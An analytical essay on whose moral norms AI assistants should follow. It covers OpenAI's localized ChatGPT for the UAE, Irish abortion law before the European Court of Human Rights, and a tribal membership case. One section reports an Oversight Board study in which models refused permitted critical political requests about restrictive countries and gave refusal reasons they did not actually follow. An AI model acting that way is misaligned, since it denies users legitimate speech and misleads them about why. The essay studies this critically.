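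Here w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls them towards the record, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates the record. The simulations set both α and λ to 0.1 by default, so the assistant doubles the lag. If λ rises to 1, the assistant adds only 10 per cent to the lag. A fast-learning assistant therefore does much less harm in the model, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make a real system unstable.

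In this basic version, conditions change at the same speed whatever people do, and only the users fall behind. The norm itself slows down in an extension where institutions follow the population's average values:

speed of the norm = v / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

The new term, κ, is how quickly institutions respond to people. If κ equals w, the norm moves at half the outside speed without assistants and at a third of the outside speed with the default assistants. When people change slowly, their institutions also change more slowly, which gives people less to adapt to.

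These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real users. The model assumes that everyone has an assistant, that all users and assistants respond with the same strengths, and that values shift smoothly under simple pulls. It also assumes that conditions move in the right direction, so it counts any lag as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an attachment to past values could protect people if, for example, their society were abandoning human rights.

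The model also leaves out people's beliefs about each other's views, which were the problem in Riyadh. An assistant that reflected a man's own values would have told him that women should be allowed to work, which he already thought. The danger in his case would come from the assistant misjudging what other people believed.

In the model's closest extension to this case, the assistant filters what users learn about the world. If half of what users perceive reflects the assistant's old record of their values, the lag under the default settings is 4.5 times what it would be without an assistant. An outdated picture of what neighbours believe might have a similar effect, but the model does not test this. Developers could reduce the risk by having an assistant give the survey date and question behind any claim about what people in a country think, and say when it has no survey.

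## ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates: a government speaking for a region

The researchers in Riyadh asked men in private what they thought, but a company adapting a chatbot for a whole country may find it easier to ask the government. In February 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

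People familiar with the project said the new version would fit the country's language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials confirmed much less, telling Albergotti that the version was for the country's government to use. The claim about the monarchy's political line rests on one unnamed person, and it describes what the UAE wanted, which may differ from what OpenAI agreed to build.

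The same report said that OpenAI would keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE and would change it only for content that Emirati law prohibits. Users would then see a notice. For example, in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone who asks about gay rights might read that the request violates local law.

A civil servant who drafts letters with a tool that follows the government's line is in much the same position as a press officer, but a resident who asks ChatGPT about politics or family life hasn't agreed to speak for anyone. There could be many such residents, since OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

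*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. Under one of them, the emirate's government is converting policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot already covers food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. According to a senior official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), this partnership began early in 2026. The report on the tuned ChatGPT appeared at about the same time, but that doesn't show that the two projects are the same.

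Relying on a government's norms is easy to justify when checking a food import against a published regulation, because the check doesn't depend on what residents think of the regulation. But OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring its models to the country's businesses and schools as well as its government. A pupil may ask a school's chatbot whether the country is well governed, which the chatbot can't answer by checking an import regulation.

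### What OpenAI lets a government change

OpenAI published its localization policy the same day Albergotti's report appeared. The policy mentions Estonia, where the company was testing a student version of ChatGPT built around the local curriculum, but not the UAE.

OpenAI has some rules, which it calls red lines, that apply wherever people use its models. The company says it will not allow the models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, manipulate people on a large scale, undermine their autonomy or erode their participation in civic life. It also promises to protect privacy.

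Further rules cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything added.

The October 2025 Model Spec states that localization should never override rules above the weakest class, "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). A company needs an exception like this to operate under local law, but it is a wide one in a country that restricts political speech. A 2021 Emirati decree, for instance, makes it a crime to publish material online that mocks the state or damages its reputation.

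An answer about a ruler's record might contain five favourable facts and five unfavourable ones. If the law forbids stating four of the unfavourable facts, the reader gets five in favour and one against, all of them true. A notice helps by giving the reader reason to distrust that balance, but it can't restore the original one.

The promises also do not cover every case. OpenAI encourages organisations that run their own ChatGPT accounts, and developers who build on its models, to follow the consumer rules, but does not require it. A version made for a government would probably fall into one of these groups, so the red lines would still apply to it but the promises about facts and notices might not. However, OpenAI's localization policy describes its rules as applying everywhere, so the company may intend more than the Model Spec requires.

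OpenAI also promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages, which are instructions it adds to a conversation, to compromise objectivity on purpose in products like ChatGPT. According to Albergotti, however, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country by further training the finished model, a method the promise does not mention.

Further training also makes honest notices harder to produce. A filter can record what it deletes, but a model that has learned to avoid a subject may never write anything about it to delete. The notice then depends on the model recognising what it would have written without that training.

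OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. Summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention localization. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version adds principles on social norms, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), which also quotes OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

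### Most residents are not citizens

The UAE had about 11.3 million residents in 2024, by official estimate. Researchers still rely on official figures for the number of citizens from 2010, when there were 947,997 in a population of 8.26 million, or 11.5 per cent. Indians are the largest group of foreigners.

Foreign residents cannot vote, and citizens have little electoral power. The Federal National Council reviews draft laws but cannot veto them. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members and choose which citizens may vote for the other half. About 399,000 people were on the voting list in 2023. The government can make law for everyone in the country, but it has only a weak claim that citizens have authorised it to represent them, and a weaker claim that foreigners have.

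Good evidence on how citizens and foreign residents differ on moral questions is scarce, partly because many surveys leave out most of the population. Polls for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank, have used samples of about 1,000 Emirati citizens. Gallup's earlier polls in the country covered citizens and Arab expatriates but not the many residents from South Asia.

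A difference between citizens and foreigners could easily determine which view is in the majority. If 80 per cent of citizens and 40 per cent of foreigners thought unmarried daughters should live at home, a survey of citizens would show a large majority in favour, but a survey of all residents, using the 2010 proportions, would show only about 45 per cent. Both surveys could be accurate, and a company that wanted "the Emirati view" would have to choose between them.

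A 2022 federal decree lets non-Muslims in the United Arab Emirates, whether citizens or foreigners, marry and divorce under a civil code instead of the rules based on Islamic law. A chatbot that described only one set of Emirati family norms would therefore reflect less variety than the country's own law allows.

The 24-year-old who wants to rent a flat could be one of these foreign residents, born in Sharjah, one of the seven emirates, to parents from the Indian state of Kerala. Her birth there does not make her an Emirati citizen. Her reference group probably includes other Keralan families in Sharjah, aunts in India and colleagues from a dozen countries. Emirati citizens have the best claim to call the place theirs, but their opinion of unmarried daughters may have almost no effect on whether her relatives gossip about her.

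### A people cannot vote on who belongs to it

Before a population can democratically decide whose norms count, somebody has to decide who the population is. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great writers on democracy had neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in an influential 1983 essay. To decide by vote who belongs to the people, we must already know who may vote. If we vote on that too, we need an electorate for that earlier vote, and so on without end.

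The choice of electorate can determine the result. A country with 1 million adult citizens and 9 million adult foreigners might hold a vote on whether long-term residents should become voters. If 30 per cent of citizens and 90 per cent of foreigners are in favour, the proposal loses by 70 to 30 when only citizens vote and wins by 84 to 16 when everyone does. A majority of each electorate supports its result, so we cannot use majority rule to decide which result to accept.

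The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought each people should be left to define itself. Dahl replied that a ruling party could then declare its own members to be the people, hold fair votes among them and call the result a democracy. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that the electorate should include all adult members of a political community, except transients and people proved mentally incompetent.

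That rule would include most long-term foreign residents if they count as members, but the exception for transients is hard to apply in the UAE. Most foreigners there need a visa that depends on a job, an investment or a relative, and they have to renew it, so an engineer who has lived in Dubai for 25 years may still officially be a temporary visitor. If the government decides who is transient through the visas it issues, it also decides who belongs to the people, and Dahl's objection to Schumpeter applies again.

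### Should everyone affected count?

Robert Goodin proposed a more radical answer in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Countries usually give votes to people who share a territory or a nationality. Goodin argues that these ties matter because people who share them tend to affect each other's interests, so it would be better to give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. This is called the all-affected principle.

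The principle is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. A tax on foreigners affects foreigners if it passes but perhaps not if it fails. Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts that this could mean giving almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything.

Many critics see that consequence as a reason to reject the principle, which gives someone with a trivial interest in a decision the same vote as someone whose home depends on it. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) suggest giving people power in proportion to their stakes instead. But somebody has to measure the stakes, and many small ones can outweigh a large one. If the daughter's stake in moving out is 10, each parent's is 3 and ten other relatives have 0.5 each, her family's stakes add up to 11 and they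 can outvote her.

Robert Nozick had already given an example that casts doubt on the principle itself. If four men propose to a woman, her decision greatly affects all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Some decisions belong to one person even though they matter to others, and the daughter's decision to rent a flat may be one of them, however much it upsets her parents.

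A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who must obey a government's laws. It would include foreign residents of the UAE but not the aunts in Kerala. This seems the better rule for deciding who should have a voice in legislation, because it connects the right to a say with the duty to obey. It still leaves hard cases, such as tourists, who must also obey the law during a short stay.

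These principles are meant for decisions that a group has to make together. A country needs a single traffic code even when people disagree about what it should say, but it doesn't need a single answer to whether 24-year-olds should live with their parents. A chatbot can advise one woman on her own circumstances without setting a rule for anyone else, so it can often avoid the boundary problem by leaving the decision to the user. A developer who trains one answer into the model for everybody in a country faces the problem again.

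### The government's case

The Emirati government can reasonably argue that a company should listen to it, because it alone can make law that binds everyone in the country. A company that ignores the law may lose its licence or expose its local staff to prosecution, and its users then lose the service. Albergotti notes that the UAE has also been trying for years to develop its own models that are good at Arabic and reflect its culture, so if OpenAI refused, the government might turn to another supplier.

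A company that distrusts the government also has to find somebody else to speak for the country. It could choose exiles, a human rights group or a polling firm, but an American company would still be making the choice. An Emirati could fairly object that this is an imposition too, particularly if whoever the company chose shared its staff's views.

Counting every resident equally would create a different problem. Emiratis are a minority in their own country, so a model that followed the majority of residents could treat Emirati customs as fringe in the place where they developed. Many would say that foreigners who come for work should adapt to the country they have chosen, which is a serious argument for giving citizens' customs more weight than citizens' share of the population alone would justify.

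However, it is an argument about what Emiratis value, and the government's word is only one source of evidence on that. People who accept a work visa agree to obey the law, but they may not agree with local customs. Someone born in Sharjah to foreign parents didn't choose to accept a visa at all.

### Obeying a law and vouching for it

The government's strongest claim is that firms must obey its laws, but this supports less than it may seem to. A chatbot that withholds an answer because of a law can explain why in very different ways, and each explanation needs different evidence.

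| What the chatbot tells the user | What the company would need to know |
|---|---|
| The law here does not allow this answer | That the law exists and covers the request |
| People here think this is wrong | What the people in question believe, from answers they could give safely |
| This is wrong | That a moral argument for the claim succeeds |

A statute supports only a legal explanation for a restriction. The example in Albergotti's report, a notice that a request violates the law, contains only that explanation. Adding that the restriction reflects the country's values would be misleading unless somebody had checked that it did.

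Laws can be evidence of what people believe. An elected parliament has a better claim than a monarchy to represent public morals, since voters can remove its members. But law and custom can differ under any government. Saudi employers, for example, kept asking for a guardian's permission after the law stopped requiring it. A government's claim to speak for the people is hardest to check where criticizing the state is a crime. People who disagree have good reason to keep quiet, so a lack of public criticism is very weak evidence of agreement.

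The October 2025 Model Spec shows how a model could report a norm without endorsing it. When a user asks about jirgas, councils of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the recommended answer explains what they do and why people value them, and adds that critics say some rulings conflict with national law or human rights. Telling the user that modern courts should replace jirgas counts as a violation. A model could describe an Emirati law the same way, by stating what it requires, who made it and who objects.

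Most speech laws prohibit publishing certain material, whereas a political line would require a chatbot to promote a particular view of the government. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance covers prohibitions more clearly than it covers required promotion. But a government that can legislate without an elected parliament could make its political line a legal requirement at any time. The exception itself would then set no limit, and OpenAI would have to rely on its red lines against manipulation and eroding civic participation.

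### How one country's restrictions can reach users elsewhere

A restriction on speech in one country can affect a language model's answers in another country where it doesn't apply. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether this happens. The Board is a panel of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the models tested was Meta's, but the company had no role in the research.

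In March 2026 the Board put seven kinds of political request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers. It sent every request in English from Australia, where none of the ten places' laws apply.

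| Type of request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence, or satirise it | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for critical material showed a clear difference in refusals. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusing these requests were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places (confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The test is good evidence of a gap, but with only five places in each group, it gives a poor estimate of the gap's size.

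In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused a Brisbane protester's request for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand. It replied that it could not criticise the king or violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Thai law had no authority over the protester, so the refusal was not legal compliance in any ordinary sense. The model had applied the rules of the country being discussed, although the user was in a different one.

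A model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one, though. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince and all five against China's president. Some refusals cited a rule against criticising any political leader, yet the model made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. If models can cite rules they don't follow, a company can't rely on them to write accurate notices about omitted content.

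The refusals might also reflect concern for users' safety. When models answered the question about protests, they were more likely to find no good reason to protest if the government was restrictive than if it was permissive. Of the 232 such answers about restrictive governments, 57 per cent mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 about permissive ones. That concern makes sense for someone in Bangkok but less for someone in Brisbane, although a protester there may have relatives who could suffer for it.

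The Board did not test the UAE, and other limits also affect how far the results apply there. The researchers tested the underlying models, not consumer products such as ChatGPT, and used only a few prompts in one language. Some models accounted for most of the gap. The figures for individual models also need caution because they are inconsistent. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write critical material, but its refusal rate for Taiwan is listed as 25 per cent in a table. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so the laws of the place being criticised cannot fully explain the pattern.

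The Board did not determine the cause. Models may have learned the pattern from their initial training text or from later training, or companies may have restricted them on purpose. The remedy depends partly on the cause, but some measures would help in any case. Social media companies often block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users which country's restriction caused a refusal.

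### When the government's view is already in the training data

A government can influence a chatbot without passing a law or signing a contract. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Hannah Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media already affects language models through their training text. The researchers compared answers across languages and found that models favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

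That comparison could not establish the cause, since such countries differ in many other ways. The researchers then looked more closely at China. They found that the kind of data developers use for training included news scripted or coordinated by the Chinese state. When they trained an openly available model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered more favourably when asked the same questions in Chinese instead of English.

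The extra training is the best evidence for the proposed cause, because the researchers controlled the text used in it. It shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much state media contributes to the difference between languages in commercial products. Chinese and English texts about China also differ for other reasons. The study measured how favourable answers were, so it does not explain the refusals that the Oversight Board found using English alone.

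If the explanation is right, the state becomes a norm holder by default. No official has to ask for a political line, and the developer may not know that the model has learned one. Training a model on more local text to make it sound more local could strengthen the effect, since the local press may print what the government wants.

The answers people got would then depend on the language they used, though no one had chosen this. Residents of the UAE use Arabic, English, Hindi, Malayalam, Urdu and many other languages. Two neighbours in Sharjah could ask the same question about the government in different languages, and one could get a more favourable answer than the other. OpenAI's notices would not alert either of them, because nobody had removed anything from the answers.

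## Abortion in Ireland: a court's reading of a nation's morals

The Irish government has a much better claim than the Emirati one to speak for its people, because Irish voters elect it and must approve any change to the constitution. In 2010 that claim helped Ireland defend its near-total ban on abortion before the European Court of Human Rights. The judges accepted that the ban rested on the "profound moral views of the Irish people", relying heavily on a 1983 referendum. In 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to repeal the constitutional amendment approved in that referendum.

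### The room the Court leaves each state

On moral questions, the European Court of Human Rights gives each state some freedom, called the margin of appreciation, to decide how far to restrict a right. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court applied this margin to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for teenagers. English courts had convicted its British publisher under obscenity law, mainly because of passages about sex, and ordered the destruction of hundreds of copies.

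The judges found no violation of the publisher's freedom of expression. They wrote that European countries share no single conception of morals and that opinions were changing fast. They thought national authorities were usually better placed than foreign judges to decide what morality required, because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". But the Court still makes the final decision, and it examines both the aim of a restriction and whether it is necessary.

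Most member states had let the book circulate, but the judges answered that each state could go by the views in its own territory. Opinion also seemed to differ within the United Kingdom, since prosecutors in Northern Ireland had brought no case and a Scottish case had failed. The judges replied that local conditions might explain these differences too. The Court therefore defers to the state, but lets it go by the views of smaller areas within its territory.

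The margin is normally narrow when a restriction affects an important part of someone's life or identity. It is wider when European states disagree, especially about a sensitive moral question.

### Three women who travelled to England

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It recognised "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the mother's equal right to life. In 1992 Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that a suicidal 14-year-old, pregnant after a rape, could have an abortion because her life was at risk, but that a risk to a woman's health alone was not enough.

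The European Court of Human Rights' *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010) concerned three women who went to England for abortions in early 2005:

- A was poor, unmarried and a recovering alcoholic with a history of depression. Her four children were in foster care, and she feared that another pregnancy would harm her health and her chances of getting them back. She borrowed €650 from a moneylender to pay for the trip.
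- B did not want to raise a child on her own at that time in her life.
- C was in remission from a rare cancer. She feared the pregnancy would bring it back and said she could not get clear advice about the risk in Ireland.

C won unanimously, and the Court awarded her €15,000. In her case, the judges were enforcing a right that Ireland itself recognised. Irish law already allowed an abortion if her life was in danger, but parliament had never set up a procedure for establishing whether it was. Any doctor who judged the risk wrongly faced prosecution under an 1861 law.

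A and B lost by eleven votes to six. The majority accepted that the ban interfered with their private lives but held that it protected Irish morals and struck a fair balance. The majority also acknowledged that most European states allowed abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did, and that only three had stricter laws. A could have had an abortion on grounds of health and well-being in about 40 states, and B on grounds of well-being in about 35.

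Normally such agreement would narrow the margin. The majority reasoned that it did not here because European states had no common view of when life begins. If a state could decide whether a foetus had a right to life, it could also decide how to weigh that right against the mother's. The majority added that Irish women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion and get information and medical care at home.

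The six dissenters replied that the Court had not been asked to decide when life begins. Most European states, they said, agreed that a woman's health and well-being mattered more than the life of the foetus, even if they disagreed about when that life began. The dissenters also thought the argument about travel was circular, since the women were complaining about having to travel. They called it "a real and dangerous new departure" to let one nation's moral views override a European consensus. Strasbourg Observers (2011), a legal blog, agreed with them.

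In effect, the dissenters wanted to take the norm from most European states rather than from Ireland alone. Judge Finlay Geoghegan, who sat for Ireland and voted with the majority, objected that states can have similar laws for different reasons. Other states might have legalised abortion without recognising any public interest in protecting unborn life, in which case they had never weighed the two interests as Ireland had. Her objection is a fair warning against inferring moral views from laws, but it applies equally to inferring Irish moral views from the Irish constitution.

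### What the old votes showed

In 1983 the amendment passed by 841,233 votes to 416,136, or 67 per cent to 33. Turnout was just under 54 per cent, so about 36 per cent of the electorate voted for it. Nobody under 45 at the time of the judgment had been old enough to vote in the referendum.

The Irish government also relied on referendums in 1992 and 2002, when voters rejected proposals to remove the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion. The 2002 proposal failed by 50.4 per cent to 49.6. These results are hard to interpret because people who wanted to keep the suicide ground would vote No, but so might people who opposed all abortion. Both proposals still let doctors act to save a woman's life from other risks. The judges acknowledged that no referendum since 1983 had offered voters a wider right to abortion.

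The judges also gave weight to the 2008 referendum in which Ireland rejected the Lisbon Treaty, an agreement to reform the European Union. Researchers had found that mistaken beliefs about how the treaty would affect abortion, tax and conscription contributed to the result. But a voter could object to other countries changing Ireland's abortion law and still want Ireland to change it.

Finally, the judges cited public consultations, which they said revealed "profoundly differing opinions". That is a strange basis for a claim about Irish people's moral views. In a consultation in 2000, most of the more than 100,000 submissions favoured an absolute ban, but about 92 per cent of them were signatures on petitions, and people who sign petitions are not a random sample.

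### What the polls showed

The women's lawyers relied on surveys. The most detailed was a telephone survey of 3,000 people aged 18 to 45, which a state agency had commissioned in 2003. It repeated questions from a 1986 survey about when a woman should be able to choose an abortion.

| Circumstance | Agreed in 1986 | Agreed in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy seriously endangers her life | 57% | 90% |
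| Pregnancy seriously endangers her health | 46% | 86% |
| Pregnancy results from rape | 51% | 86% |
| Evidence that the child will be deformed | 31% | 70% |

In 2003, 51 per cent said a woman should always have the choice, and 8 per cent said she never should. But in a 2007 poll for a campaign to legalise abortion, 43 per cent agreed that a woman should have the right to an abortion if she thought it was in her best interests, and 51 per cent did not.

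The judges called these polls "limited" and decided that they did not outweigh the state's opinion of its people's morals. The 2003 survey left out everyone over 45, who were probably more conservative. But 86 per cent of the people aged 18 to 45 favoured allowing abortion when pregnancy seriously endangered a woman's health. Even if that age group made up only half of all adults, just over 14 per cent of older people would have had to agree to make a national majority. Unless the survey was badly wrong, Ireland's constitution was stricter than most people wanted in such cases.

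The evidence therefore bears differently on A and B. It supports A's case if her depression and the risk to her sobriety counted as serious dangers to her health. B made no such claim by the time she travelled, and the polls suggest the country was almost evenly divided on a woman's right to choose an abortion for her own reasons. The judges missed this difference by treating "the moral views of the Irish people" as one thing.

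### Ninety-nine citizens

In 2016 Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, set up a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment, among other topics. The Assembly was meant to resemble the population, like the public panels that some AI developers have since consulted about a model's rules. A polling company recruited 99 members using quotas for age, sex, social class and region. According to the Assembly's *Selection of members*, the company accepted no volunteers and excluded anyone who had campaigned on the issues.

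The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the Assembly, told a committee of the Oireachtas (2017) that members heard from 25 experts, 17 campaigning and other groups, and six women whose pregnancies the amendment had affected. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) notes that members could question witnesses and that the public could watch the proceedings online.

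The Citizens' Assembly (2017) then voted in secret. Members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the constitutional provision in full, and 51 to 38 to recommend replacing it with wording that would let parliament legislate on abortion. Ninety-one per cent supported legal abortion where there was a serious risk to the woman's health, and 64 per cent supported it without restriction as to reasons. About half of that 64 per cent wanted a limit of 12 weeks, and most of the rest wanted 22.

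*Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, an article by the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, quoted a critic who called the Assembly "flawed" and doubted that most Irish people wanted what it proposed. Some doubt was reasonable, because with about 90 people voting, chance alone could move a result of 64 per cent by ten points either way. People willing to give up so many weekends may also differ from those who refuse, even if their ages and jobs match. After a meeting in January 2018, officials discovered that seven new members had been recruited improperly, but they had joined after the votes on abortion.

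Members had also learned far more about the subject than most voters, so their answers may show what the public would think after five weekends of evidence, but not what it already thought. Laffoy told the committee that the Assembly could only recommend and that the people would decide.

### The vote of 2018

Ipsos MRBI's *Eighth Amendment Referendum* (2018) reports that 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the amendment on 25 May 2018, on a turnout of 64 per cent. That share is close to the Assembly's 64 per cent, but the questions were different. Referendum voters were deciding whether to replace the constitutional provision, not which abortions to allow, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*.

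Age divided voters most. Ipsos MRBI's *Exit Poll Results* (2018) put the Yes vote at 87 per cent among people aged 18 to 24, 83 per cent among those aged 25 to 34 and 74 per cent among those aged 35 to 49. It was 63 per cent in the next group and 40 per cent in the oldest. *Irish Times exit poll projects Ireland has voted by landslide to repeal* reported a Yes vote of 77 per cent in Dublin and 60 per cent in rural areas. Dublin and rural areas would therefore each have voted on their own to repeal the amendment, but the oldest voters would have kept it.

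In a separate exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, 72 per cent of women and 65 per cent of men reported voting Yes. The poll overstated the total Yes vote by three points, more than the 1.6-point margin of error that McShane (2018) had estimated in *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll*. The true figures for women and men were probably a little lower too.

Even this result needs interpreting. In The Irish Times' *Ireland's abortion referendum result in five charts*, one opponent of repeal lamented that people had "voted for abortion", while another acknowledged that many Yes voters were in favour of choice rather than of abortion itself. The second reading better fits the exit poll reported by RTÉ (2018), in which 84 per cent of Yes voters named the right to choose among the issues that mattered most to them. Someone can think abortion is wrong and still think the state should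 not forbid it, but the phrase "profound moral views" obscures this distinction.

### Did the Court misread the country, or did the country change?

Opinion changed after 1983. In 1986 fewer than half of people accepted abortion even when pregnancy seriously endangered a woman's health, so the judges' reading would have been reasonable then. By 2003 that reading was out of date on serious risks to health, and the judges had the figures available to them.

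Some of the change came from younger people replacing older ones. In 1983, 33 per cent of voters opposed the amendment, and in 2018, 66 per cent voted to repeal it. Among the oldest group in 2018, all of whom had been old enough to vote in 1983, only about 40 per cent voted for repeal. The comparison is rough, because this group may have been more conservative than average in 1983, and people could oppose the amendment then without supporting legal abortion.

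Nobody can know how a referendum in 2010 would have gone. RTÉ reported that Yes voters in 2018 seemed to have made up their minds long before, but people often misremember when they formed an opinion. A voter might also have accepted abortion for health reasons but voted to keep the amendment, for fear that parliament would go further. The surveys can show that the Court's description of Irish opinion was too simple, but not that voters would have repealed the amendment eight years earlier.

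### A majority's disapproval is not enough

In *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights limited how a government can use even good evidence that most people disapprove of something. Russia gave same-sex couples no legal recognition, and its government cited traditional family values and widespread opposition to same-sex relationships. The Court ruled against Russia by 14 votes to 3, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

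The judges did not dispute that most Russians disapproved. They held that a minority's rights would become "merely theoretical" if its members could exercise them only with the majority's acceptance. States could choose how to recognise same-sex couples and did not have to offer marriage, but they could not refuse recognition altogether. In an earlier case against Italy, the Court had mentioned that most Italians supported such recognition. It now said that this support had not been decisive, so Russia could not rely on public disapproval.

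*Fedotova* does not overrule *A, B and C*. The Court saw no evidence that recognising same-sex couples would harm anyone else, whereas Ireland claimed to be protecting the unborn. The Court had also held that the Convention gives no general right to abortion. Still, the cases are hard to reconcile on how much agreement among European states matters, because a clear trend among them helped to narrow the margin of appreciation in *Fedotova*, but agreement among a large majority of them did not in *A, B and C*.

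### When should judges defer?

In his dissent in *Fedotova*, Judge Wojtyczek defended deference on democratic grounds. The Convention requires states to hold free elections for their legislatures, and he argued that there should be "no social transformation without representation". States that want to protect new rights can sign further treaties, which states that object can decline to join. This argument is weak in a country without free elections, such as the United Arab Emirates, but it was strong in Ireland, where the people had voted directly for the ban.

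Another reason is stability. People and hospitals need to know what the law is, and a constitution should not change whenever a poll does. The 2003 and 2007 surveys gave different impressions of support for a woman's right to choose, and people can answer a poll without facing any consequences. Foreign judges also have reason to be modest. If they wrongly defer to a country, its voters can still correct the law, as Irish voters did in 2018, but voters can't easily undo a decision that wrongly overrules their country.

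These are good reasons to respect the 1983 vote as law. A referendum binds people who voted against it and people who were too young to vote, until another referendum replaces it. But the vote becomes weaker evidence of what people believe as opinions change and voters die. The Court treated the vote as both law and evidence of current belief. It could have deferred to Ireland's constitution without claiming to know what the Irish people still thought.

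Voters could correct the law only when the government and parliament gave them a referendum. Meanwhile, women like A and B had to keep travelling abroad for abortions. In 2007, 4,686 women who had abortions in England and Wales gave Irish addresses. The cost was heaviest for those who, like A, had to borrow the fare.

Judges can also be modest without taking a government's word about its people. In *Handyside*, the Court deferred to national authorities because they were in continuous contact with their societies at a time of rapid change. A government in such contact should be able to produce recent evidence of what its people think. But in *A, B and C*, the judges left three women to prove that the country had changed. The Irish government could have commissioned a survey of adults of all ages about the particular abortions it prohibited. After voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in June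 2008, researchers working for the government had surveyed 2,101 people about their reasons by the end of July.

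## Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez: members who reject their community's rule

Unlike Irish women, who could vote on the law that led them to travel to England for abortions, Julia Martinez's children had no vote on the rule that excluded them from Santa Clara Pueblo, because the rule itself denied them membership. The Pueblo, an American Indian tribe in northern New Mexico, had about 1,200 members living on its land and about 150 living elsewhere in the 1970s. Martinez was a member and wanted to remain one, but she sued because she thought her community's rule was unjust. Philosophers have since used her case to test theories about internal minorities.

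### The rule of 1939

The 1935 constitution of Santa Clara Pueblo did not distinguish between mothers and fathers. A child with one parent from outside could join if "recognized and adopted by the council", the Pueblo's governing body. In 1939 the council replaced this approach with a fixed rule that children of men who married outsiders were members, but children of women who did were not. The council also ended naturalisation, so an outside husband could not make his children eligible by joining the Pueblo himself.

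The New Mexico federal district court's decision in *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975) attributes the change to a sudden increase in marriages with outsiders, which strained the Pueblo's resources.

Martinez married Myles Martinez, a Navajo, in 1941. Their children grew up in the Pueblo, spoke its language, Tewa, and took part in its religious ceremonies. But they could not vote, hold office or inherit their mother's home. They had no right to hunt, fish or farm there, and would have no right to stay after she died. They would have been members if their parents had never married, because the council accepted the children of unmarried Santa Clara women whoever the father was.

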